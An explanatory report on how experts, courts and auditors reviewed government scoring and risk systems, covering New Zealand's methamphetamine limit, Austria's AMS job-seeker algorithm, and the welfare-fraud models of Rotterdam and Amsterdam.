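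Housing New Zealand had begun to move away from evicting tenants before Gluckman's report ended the use of the old limit. In late 2016 it began to put more effort into keeping tenants in their homes. In December 2017 it signalled that it would stop ending tenancies over methamphetamine smoking, and in early 2018 it stopped suspending people.

Gluckman had been in the post since 2009, throughout the years when the agency was removing tenants. No minister before Twyford asked him to review the limit, although the post also allowed him to comment on scientific questions in public. The health ministry had copied the Australian figure, the tribunal relied on the ministry, and the housing agency relied on both. The agency's managers treated the tests as an operational matter and did not explain the consequences for tenants to the board.

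The agency also had more to fear from being too lax than from being too strict. Its contractors and a trade union worried about exposure, and under a 2016 safety law its directors could face prison for recklessly endangering people. Testing companies had promoted the idea that any property might be contaminated. Evicted tenants had little power to resist.

### Objections and the law after 2018

The industry complained mainly about money that people had already spent. The Restoration Industry Association's *Meth Report 'Kick in the Guts' to Those Who Paid to Decontaminate* (2018) reported that owners had paid thousands of dollars for cleaning, beyond what insurance covered. Those losses are a reason to regret the old limit, but they don't justify keeping it.

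A better scientific objection is that methamphetamine can move from walls and furnishings into the air, and safety limits based on swabs do not account for what people breathe in. The 2016 guideline treated airborne residue as adding little to exposure. The 30-fold margin also leaves some room for error, but research on people living in these homes would answer the question better than another model.

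In May 2018, the same month as Gluckman's report, the High Court ruled that landlords had to comply with the 2017 standard and its limit of 1.5. The new threshold applied to state tenants at once, but private landlords faced two conflicting limits. Testers and insurers kept using 1.5 as the threshold for contamination, according to *Meth contamination rules*, published by the property management company Summit.

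The *Residential Tenancies (Managing Methamphetamine Contamination) Regulations 2026* (New Zealand Government, 2026) took effect on 16 April 2026, turning Gluckman's advice into law almost eight years after he gave it. Landlords must now decontaminate any area with more than 15 micrograms. Above 30, a home counts as uninhabitable unless only a minor area is affected. The rules also bar adding swabs together, a method Gluckman had criticised, according to Summit's 2026 factsheet. The landlords' federation welcomed the threshold because it rested on the chief science adviser's evidence (NZPIF's *Property Investors Welcome New Rules On Meth Contamination*).

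### The adviser's office since Gluckman

The biochemist Juliet Gerrard succeeded Gluckman in 2018 and left in June 2024. She had a small team, most of it based at the University of Auckland. The government did not replace her for almost a year, and in October 2024 it was winding up the office, according to RNZ. The prime minister's staff said an appointment had to wait for a review of the science system, which Gluckman was leading.

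In May 2025 the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, appointed John Roche, the chief science adviser at the Ministry for Primary Industries, as his own chief science adviser. Roche also became deputy chair of a new science and technology advisory council, which Gluckman's review had recommended and which Gluckman joined as a member. The science minister chairs the council, so it is less independent of ministers than a lone adviser who can speak in public. It advises on priorities for science funding, with a focus on economic benefits, according to the Science Media Centre's *New Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and Council revealed* (2025). Roche would still handle a request like Twyford's.

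## Austria's job-seeker scoring system and its Institute of Technology Assessment

Austria's public employment service gave up a scoring system for job seekers in 2020, after criticism from technology assessors and an order from a regulator. It defended the system in court for five years and won, but by then it had long since deleted the system.

The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS) helps unemployed people find work and pays for some of their training. The idea for its job-seeker scoring system dates from about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for this help, according to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*. The AMS began developing the system in 2016. In a letter to a campaign group, it named the research company Synthesis Forschung as the designer of the calculation (AMS 2019). The system was officially called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem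 (AMAS), or "labour market opportunities assistance system", but the press called it the AMS algorithm. A trial began in November 2018, and the AMS planned to require its advisers to use the system from 1 January 2021.

### How the scoring worked

*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a decision by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the ten pieces of information AMAS used about each job seeker: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the local job market and how long the AMS had been handling the person's case. A statistical model fitted to past job seekers' records used these to estimate the person's chance of finding work.

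The model made a short-term forecast and a long-term one. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, give the cut-offs that sorted people into groups:

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Quick placement and little training |
| Medium | Everyone else | The most support, including expensive training |
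| Low | Less than 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Mainly counselling from an outside organisation |

The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the prospects of people in the high and low groups. People in the low group could still have received 90–95% of support measures, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, but not the expensive specialist training.

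Synthesis published an illustrative version of the model in October 2018. It lowered a person's score by 0.14 for being a woman, which caused most of the public anger. The model also counted care duties, such as looking after children, only for women. The president of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had shown hardly any effect on men's job prospects.

The effect of losing 0.14 depends on the person's other characteristics, because the score is not itself a percentage. In logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, subtracting 0.14 from the score multiplies the odds of finding work by e^−0.14, or about 0.87. If the model gives a man a 68% chance of short-term work, his odds are 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.13. A woman with an otherwise identical record has odds of about 1.85, or a 65% chance. He goes into the high group and she goes into the medium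 group, where she gets more help.

The same deduction can hurt a woman near the lower cut-off. If the long-term forecast used the same weight, a man with a 27% chance would be in the medium group, while a woman with the same record would have a 24% chance and fall into the low group. On these assumptions, the deduction moves a woman down a group if a man with her record would score between 66% and 69%, or between 25% and 28%. Whether women as a whole would have gained or lost support depends on how many were close to each cut-off, which cannot be worked out from the weight alone.

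### Predicting work and predicting who benefits from help

The AMS assumed that people with low chances of finding work would also benefit least from expensive help. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have justified the plan, because a forecast of who will find work does not show whose chances a training course would improve.

After the project ended, economists at WIFO, an Austrian economic research institute, tested this assumption. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* reports that employment programmes helped people with low predicted chances more than people with medium ones, and that training was not consistently less effective for the low group. *Algorithmic Profiling*, which covers the same model, reports only that it found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for the low group. Both conclude that moving money from the low group to the medium group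 would not have produced the efficiency gains the AMS expected.

This is the most serious objection to AMAS because it concerns the system's purpose, but it applies only to part of the design. The finding does not show whether the AMS could safely have spent less on people with high chances of finding work.

The AMS could have looked for this evidence before it introduced the system. The labour ministry (BMASGK) promised in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that a recognised research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly, so that the AMS could fix problems quickly. That evaluation would take place during the rollout, whereas an evidence gate would have delayed the rollout until someone had compared the effects of training on each group.

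### What the Institute of Technology Assessment found

The Institute of Technology Assessment belongs to the Austrian Academy of Sciences and contributes to the European network EPTA. Its study of the system ran from August 2019 to October 2020, according to EPTA's *AMS algorithm*. The institute worked with researchers from the Vienna University of Technology and the University of Michigan, so no one on the team worked for the AMS or the ministry that supported the system.

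Allhutter and colleagues published the first results in their February 2020 paper. They analysed documents from December 2017 to August 2019, including two papers by Synthesis, a report by Austria's Ombudsman Board, and the AMS's answers to the equal treatment ombud and to the digital-rights group epicenter.works. From these, the team could learn which choices the designers had made and how the AMS had justified them, but it could not measure how often the system misjudged women or disabled people without the records of individual job seekers.

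The team mainly criticised the AMS for presenting the system as neutral when it rested on contestable choices about the data, the categories, the cut-offs and the goal of saving money. The model explained unemployment mostly by the characteristics of unemployed people and took little account of the wider economy. It also carried existing inequalities forward, because its forecasts were based on a labour market in which employers had treated some groups worse than others.

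In *AMS Algorithm on trial*, a short paper for policymakers, Allhutter, Fischer and Mager (2020) added that administrative records give a simplified picture of someone's opportunities. For example, AMAS recorded education at only three levels. It left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing, which the AMS expected advisers to consider themselves.

The researchers also doubted that advisers would treat the score as one piece of information among many. A score can change how an adviser conducts the interview, which makes it unclear who is responsible if the result is discriminatory. In *How fair is the AMS Algorithm?*, Mager and Allhutter (2021) wrote that the score had far-reaching consequences for job seekers and called for a right to appeal.

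The institute set conditions for using such systems rather than simply telling the AMS to abandon its own. It recommended measures against discrimination, training for advisers, public consultation, and rights for job seekers to see and contest their data, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* and the team's summary, *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* (2021). It also called for enough openness about the system and its data for outsiders to evaluate it. This advice was milder than OTA's negative advice on polygraph screening.

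### The claim that the score only assisted advisers

The AMS's main defence was that AMAS did not decide anything. An adviser would see the computer's estimate, discuss it with the job seeker in a personal interview, and then choose the group. The AMS's staff guidance distinguished chances "calculated by the computer" from chances "set by the adviser", and told advisers to concentrate on the job seeker's opportunities instead of the percentages. If a job seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this in the written support agreement.

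The AMS also defended the weights, saying that the system reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market, in which women, older people and people with health problems do find it harder to get work. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the model was inaccurate, but it does not settle whether a public agency should use the forecast to decide who gets help. If employers' prejudice lowers a woman's chances, the AMS adds to her disadvantage when it refuses her an expensive course on that basis, but compensates for it when the score moves her from the high group to the medium group.

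Internal slides from the AMS (2020) weaken the claim that the adviser's judgement had replaced the computer's. In April 2020, that year's performance indicators used only the computer's values. They measured the effectiveness of training only for the medium group, and excluded the low group from measures of case length and the success of support. So if an adviser moved a client from low to medium and arranged a course that led to a job, the success apparently did not count. The AMS may have had a good reason, since managers could otherwise have improved their figures by reclassifying clients. Even so, advisers with targets to meet had less reason to spend money on clients the computer had placed in the low group.

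### The regulator's order and the first court

Austria's data protection authority opened an investigation on 10 March 2020. On 16 August it prohibited the AMS from using AMAS to process job seekers' data as of 1 January 2021, the day the system was due to become compulsory. The ban would apply only if the AMS still had no suitable legal basis by then, so parliament could in principle have allowed the system to go ahead by passing a new law.

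The authority gave two reasons, both about data protection law. It argued that a public body needs specific statutory permission to process personal data, and that the law governing the AMS described only its general tasks. In its view, profiling people produced new information about them, so a statute had to mention it expressly.

It also argued that AMAS broke Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The authority accepted that AMS guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But the guidelines were internal, so nobody outside could enforce them, and advisers with little time for each interview might routinely adopt the score.

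The AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the order. It found that existing law already let the AMS use the listed data to assess job seekers, with or without a computer. It also held that the prohibition in Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. The court said it did not have to examine whether advisers followed the guidelines in practice.

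On that reading, an agency could avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every score. The data protection authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

### When a score counts as a decision

The high court waited for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. But banks refused credit almost every time the score was too low. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else's action draws heavily on it. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise escape Article 22 by separating the scoring from the final approval.

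Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to AMAS. The score would count as an automated decision if it was decisive in placing people in a group and the placement affected them significantly, even if an adviser formally had the last word. The score could still be decisive even if training and guidelines showed that advisers used other information too.

The high court did not decide whether AMAS met this test, because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. It sent the case back and ordered an oral hearing. If the score did prove decisive, the AMS would have a legal problem, because the court found nothing in the law governing the AMS that permitted automated decisions of this kind.

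The high court rejected the authority's argument about permission in statute. It held that the strict Austrian rule did not apply, because the AMS provides job counselling as a service, without powers of compulsion. Under the GDPR, it was enough that the law clearly described the AMS's task and that the processing served that task. The same reasoning leaves job seekers with little to appeal against if an adviser refuses them expensive training, because they have no legal claim to a particular course.

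The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, this time after looking at how advisers were meant to use the score. PPC Land reports several features that persuaded it:

- Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before they settled on an assessment.
- They had instructions to correct the score when they disagreed, and the software could not overwrite a correction.
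- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it.
- Managers could see how often advisers changed scores, and could step in if someone always accepted them.

The court concluded that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". It rejected the authority's argument that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, because it found no sign that AMS staff would do so against their instructions.

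That last step is open to question. The court inferred what advisers would do largely from rules and training, and the system never became compulsory. Observing advisers would be more reliable, but even counting how often they correct scores can be misleading. An adviser who accepts 95 scores out of 100 may be deferring to the computer or may have reached the same view independently. A better test would ask some advisers to assess clients before seeing the score and others afterwards, and compare the results.

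Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) use the AMS case to examine how Article 22 applies to public bodies in general. After the case, the test these bodies must pass is demanding in principle, because a formal human sign-off is no longer enough. But the case also gives them a fairly clear list of safeguards for passing it, and none of these requires evidence that the score is valid. AMAS could therefore satisfy Article 22 and still withhold training from the people who would have benefited most.

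### Who stopped AMAS

The regulator's order ended the project. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said after the 2025 ruling that the order had forced the AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The AMS apparently deleted its work before the formal prohibition, which was due to start in January 2021. Little was left to launch when the AMS won its first appeal in December 2020.

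The Institute of Technology Assessment's contribution is harder to judge. The authority opened its investigation less than three weeks after the institute's paper came out, and it later cited expert reports on people's tendency to follow algorithms. But critics had attacked the system publicly since October 2018, and the Ombudsman Board and the equal treatment ombud had already looked into it. The institute's full report, *Der AMS-Algorithmus* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), cannot have prompted the order, because the study continued until October. The Vienna University of Technology announced its part in the work only in November, in *Socio-Technical Analysis of the so-called AMS-Algorithm* (Vitt, 2020).

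The institute and the authority were both concerned that advisers would defer to the score. The authority's order prohibiting AMAS did not rest on the institute's other objections, such as that the system was unfair to women and that its data were too simple, and the courts did not rule on either point. The institute contributed by explaining these problems publicly while the AMS was still testing the system. In February 2020 it also called for adviser training, which was among the safeguards that later helped the AMS win in court. It is unclear whether the AMS trained its staff because of the institute.

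The courts affected the law on scoring more than the fate of AMAS. The 2025 ruling ruled out an ordinary appeal, leaving the authority only an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, writes that the decision supports the tool's continued use, but the tool was no longer available. Kopf called the ruling a vindication and complained that public prejudgement of the system had shown hostility to technology.

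He also ruled out reviving AMAS, saying that too much time had passed and that the AMS would now probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. The AMS is continuing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services elsewhere in Europe. A more complex model might predict better, but its classifications would probably be harder to explain to advisers, and the explanations given to advisers for each classification helped persuade the court in 2025.

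## Dutch audit offices and welfare-fraud algorithms in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The researchers who criticised Austria's job-seeker scoring system never saw individual job seekers' records. Dutch public auditors have a legal right to see an agency's records, and since 2021 they have used that right to examine software that agencies use to look for welfare fraud, award benefits and predict crime.

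Two cases had already made welfare-fraud algorithms a political issue. From 2013 the national benefits department used a risk model to pick applications for staff to check by hand. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory, the department stopped using the model in July 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the model, because officials also picked parents in other ways. The other case was SyRI, a system that linked records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court ruled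 that the law behind SyRI infringed unacceptably on citizens' privacy, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*.

### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of the people it would investigate for breaking the rules. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports has published a detailed account of how the model worked.

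The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and gave them a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The software combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city ranked everyone on welfare by that score. Each year it selected about 1,000 people from the top of the list. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

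The score depended on 315 pieces of information. About 20 concerned language, and 54 were caseworkers' opinions of the person, including comments on their appearance. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), produced by Lighthouse with the magazine WIRED, the software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows no desire to achieve results" affected the score in the same way as praise.

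The model learned from data on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The city did not distinguish honest mistakes on a form from deliberate fraud. It had picked some of these people at random, and others because of anonymous tips or checks on whole groups, such as all the men in one postcode. The model could therefore learn whom investigators had suspected as well as who had broken the rules. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than anything else, and being young raised it.

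### The 2021 audit and the model's suspension

Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), published in April 2021. It found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. The city also never checked whether an algorithm did better than the methods it replaced.

The auditors could not trace how staff had settled the ethical questions in the fraud model. People the city called in for a check could not see what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a characteristic such as ethnic origin and so bias the results. They made six recommendations on responsibility, transparency and fairness, and the city's executive accepted them all.

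These recommendations were about controlling algorithms, and most of the pressure to stop the model came from others. Four days after the report came out, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten wrote to the city council, asking it to halt risk profiling until someone had established whether it was lawful (*Brief FNV en Platform over Gekleurde Technologie*, 2021). The national government left the matter to the city. In July the municipality drew up plans to hire an algorithm expert, set up an advisory board and make impact assessments standard (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

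Rotterdam suspended the model that year, but accounts differ on when. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, on the trade site Gemeente.nu, reports that the city switched it off at once, while Lighthouse dates the suspension to the middle of the year and the WIRED article to late in the year. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, despite changing the selection of variables four times. The audit was probably also an important cause, since the model had been running for four years before the auditors criticised it. Some later accounts credit the journalists instead. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, reports that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after Lighthouse's report, but the city had stopped using it more than a year earlier.

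### What the journalists found inside the model

Lighthouse spent nearly two years on public records requests and negotiations before it obtained the model, its code and the city's internal evaluations. Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, then accidentally included it in a file of charts. No other European agency that Lighthouse approached had been as open.

The journalists had the model itself, so they could change one fact about a person and see how the score moved. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his record step by step. The list ranked people by risk, with 30,000 the highest, and anyone above about 27,000 might face an investigation.

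| Change to the record | Places moved up | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Now a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Lighthouse Reports also scored all the training records twice, changing one characteristic for everyone and keeping the rest the same. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch on all the language measures were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

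These figures cover only whom the model flagged. To find out whether it was wrong more often about women or migrants, the journalists needed the results of the investigations, which the city withheld. Even a perfectly accurate model would flag one group more often if that group broke the rules more often. The legal objection is stronger because it does not depend on accuracy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk because of their language.

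Rotterdam's evaluation had found the model 50% better than random selection. Random selection found a breach in about 21% of cases, so the model's success rate would have been around 32%. If so, about two out of three people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance chart, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain is small for a model that used 315 facts about each person.

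Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city never ran that test, but its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said staff had run similar checks and found differences between groups.

Rotterdam did not give up on the idea of profiling people on welfare. In November 2023 the non-profit group Algorithm Audit advised in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that such profiling was acceptable only under strict conditions, and assessed which of the city's old variables could be justified. At the city council's request, the audit office examined the subject again in May 2024. It found that civil servants were still making moral choices that belonged to politicians, and recommended that the council set out the values its algorithms should follow. The city produced a framework of values in April 2025.

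### The Court of Audit's test of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks the spending and performance of the national government. The government had no set of criteria for algorithms until the court published one in January 2021. In 2022 the court applied these criteria to nine algorithms already in use. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports the results, and *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, covers them at greater length.

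The criteria cover four subjects, with ethical questions running through all of them:

- **Governance:** whether the agency has a clear purpose for the algorithm, reviews its risks, and has written agreements with any supplier.
- **Model and data:** whether the agency checks the results for errors and bias.
- **Privacy:** whether it has assessed the risks and collects only the data it needs.
- **IT controls:** whether it knows who can open or change the algorithm, and can restore an earlier version.

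An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point.

| Agency | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends councils signals about welfare payments to check | Passed | – |
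| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | No clear agreements with its supplier |
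| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Could not check its supplier's software |

The auditors deliberately chose algorithms with a large effect on people and a high chance of problems, so the six failures out of nine are not an estimate for the government as a whole. A pass means that the agency had taken measures against each main risk, but not that the algorithm gives the right answers. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and the two complex ones, for passport photographs and crime prediction, both failed.

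The identity data office had the most basic problem. It had outsourced the photograph checker without clear terms in the contract, and did not know which features the software used. It could not have told whether the software rejected people of some nationalities more often than others.

The court told ministers to put agreements with suppliers in writing, improve the algorithms' IT controls and check continuously for bias. It did not tell any agency to switch its algorithm off, and warned that stopping could also do harm. The Social Insurance Bank had tested a way to spot misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results, but the health minister halted the trial because using it nationally needed a change in the law. Staff then had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

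The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' technology and privacy officers whether the ministries could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while they fixed the faults. The officers said yes, and she accepted their answer. Because they worked for the ministries concerned, their answer was weaker evidence than a follow-up review by the Court of Audit would have been. She also reported that the agencies had started work on the auditors' findings.

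The police and the migration directorate disputed parts of the findings, which the court called worrying. The police had a fair point about the law. According to a written answer to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2022), the auditors had applied the general privacy rules to the crime-prediction system, although a separate law governs police data. The missing bias check still matters because the system learned from past crime records. If the police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, the records would show more crime there and the software would send police back.

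In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly stopped using the system. A month later the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), wrote about it in the past tense in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*. This came nearly four years after the audit, so it is hard to credit the court with the change.

The court now examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit of the ministries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its audit of the justice ministry's 2025 accounts covered another police algorithm, iTrechter.

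### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam started designing its own fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. Rotterdam had scored people who were already on welfare, whereas Amsterdam wanted to score new applications. A caseworker normally read each application and sent the suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. Smart Check would choose which applications to send instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

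To try to avoid the known mistakes, the designers used a type of model whose workings people can follow and gave it only 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

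The city then had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run further tests for it, gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
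| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but it was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. Both can be true because the share of applications that needed investigating differed between the groups. Dividing the second measure by the fourth shows that 53% of the Dutch applications needed no investigation (13.7 ÷ 25.9), against 40% of the non-Dutch ones (17.7 ÷ 43.9). When that share differs between groups, an imperfect model that improves on one measure will generally get worse on another.

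Amsterdam wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By that measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

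The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigating counted less if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one, and the reverse applied to cases that had not needed it. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a problem application. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants had widened, and the city had not checked for that.

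### The objections of benefit recipients

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of people on benefits and their advocates, advises Amsterdam on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the committee in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Because of its comments, they used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022, before the first bias tests, the committee called on the city to stop the project because it affected people's fundamental rights. The committee argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

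That is the base-rate problem from polygraph screening, and it is a good argument against using a model to look for fraud. The argument is weaker against Smart Check, which looked for any serious error in an application, because errors are more common than fraud. The committee also worried that a computer's mistakes would be harder to contest than a caseworker's, and this concern applies whether the model looks for fraud or errors. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the committee would never agree because it was too afraid of another scandal.

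Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He argued that a model could treat migrants and women fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that every smaller group would need its own check. The committee and de Zwart could only advise. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

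In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The city had decided in advance to judge the model on whether it was unbiased and whether it did better than caseworkers.

It failed both. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

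Lighthouse's analysis suggests that the model flagged so many people because the cut-off for a flag was probably too low. More than half the cases in the model's training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed the problem by raising the cut-off. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have played a part in a pilot of this size. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

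The team asked for about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot with so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam is a rare case of a government that tested its own system on real cases and then rejected it. The city could compare the model's results with those of caseworkers, and the final decision was made by someone who answered to elected councillors and had not built the model. The childcare scandal also made continuing look riskier to him than stopping. The city did not oppose algorithms in general. A month earlier, in a reply to its audit office, it had argued against a ban and praised uses such as automated parking checks (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

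The strongest criticism of the decision is that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Smart Check was no more accurate than the caseworkers and carried a new bias, so this criticism does not show that the city should have kept it. But the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag gained nothing from four years of work.

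The public record of the case is poor. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the government's public Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to most groups. It does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

### Why auditors can act, and why they come late

Dutch auditors are unusually hard to silence. Members of the Court of Audit hold their posts for life under the constitution. City councils appoint members of local audit offices for six years, and the law makes the offices' reports public, so a mayor cannot suppress them. Rekenkamer Rotterdam tells its researchers they have a right to the city's cooperation and to any documents and records they consider necessary. The UK Home Office's age committee had none of these protections, and the department could close it before it had advised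 on the software.

The value of access depends on what auditors do with it. The Court of Audit saw the models behind the algorithms it tested and could generally explain how they worked, but the identity data office could not show it what its supplier's software did. Rotterdam's audit office identified the risk of bias in 2021, but journalists were the ones who measured it, by running the model. Measuring bias requires data scientists, and the Court of Audit found that the agencies themselves did not routinely have the expertise to check for it.

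Auditors also tend to examine algorithms after the harm has happened. The Court of Audit left out algorithms that were still in a pilot, and Rotterdam had been ranking people for four years before its audit office reported. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. The court's published criteria are one way to apply auditors' standards earlier, and Amsterdam used them when it built Smart Check. However, in December 2025, the Rekenkamer Utrecht found in its *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* that Utrecht's staff did not always follow the city's rules for algorithms, so it was often unclear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks.

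Auditors cannot order a system to stop, but the Dutch data protection authority can, under the same European law that its Austrian counterpart used against the job-seeker scoring system. After the Rotterdam audit, the national government gave the authority extra money for an algorithm watchdog, which publishes regular reports on the risks of AI and algorithms. Rotterdam cited the spring 2024 edition, on democratic control of AI systems, when it planned its own policy. In its annual report for 2023, the authority warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

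The authority and the auditors both have trouble finding out which systems exist. In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tested. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had entered only 5% in the public register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

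## The UK National Screening Committee and AI in breast screening

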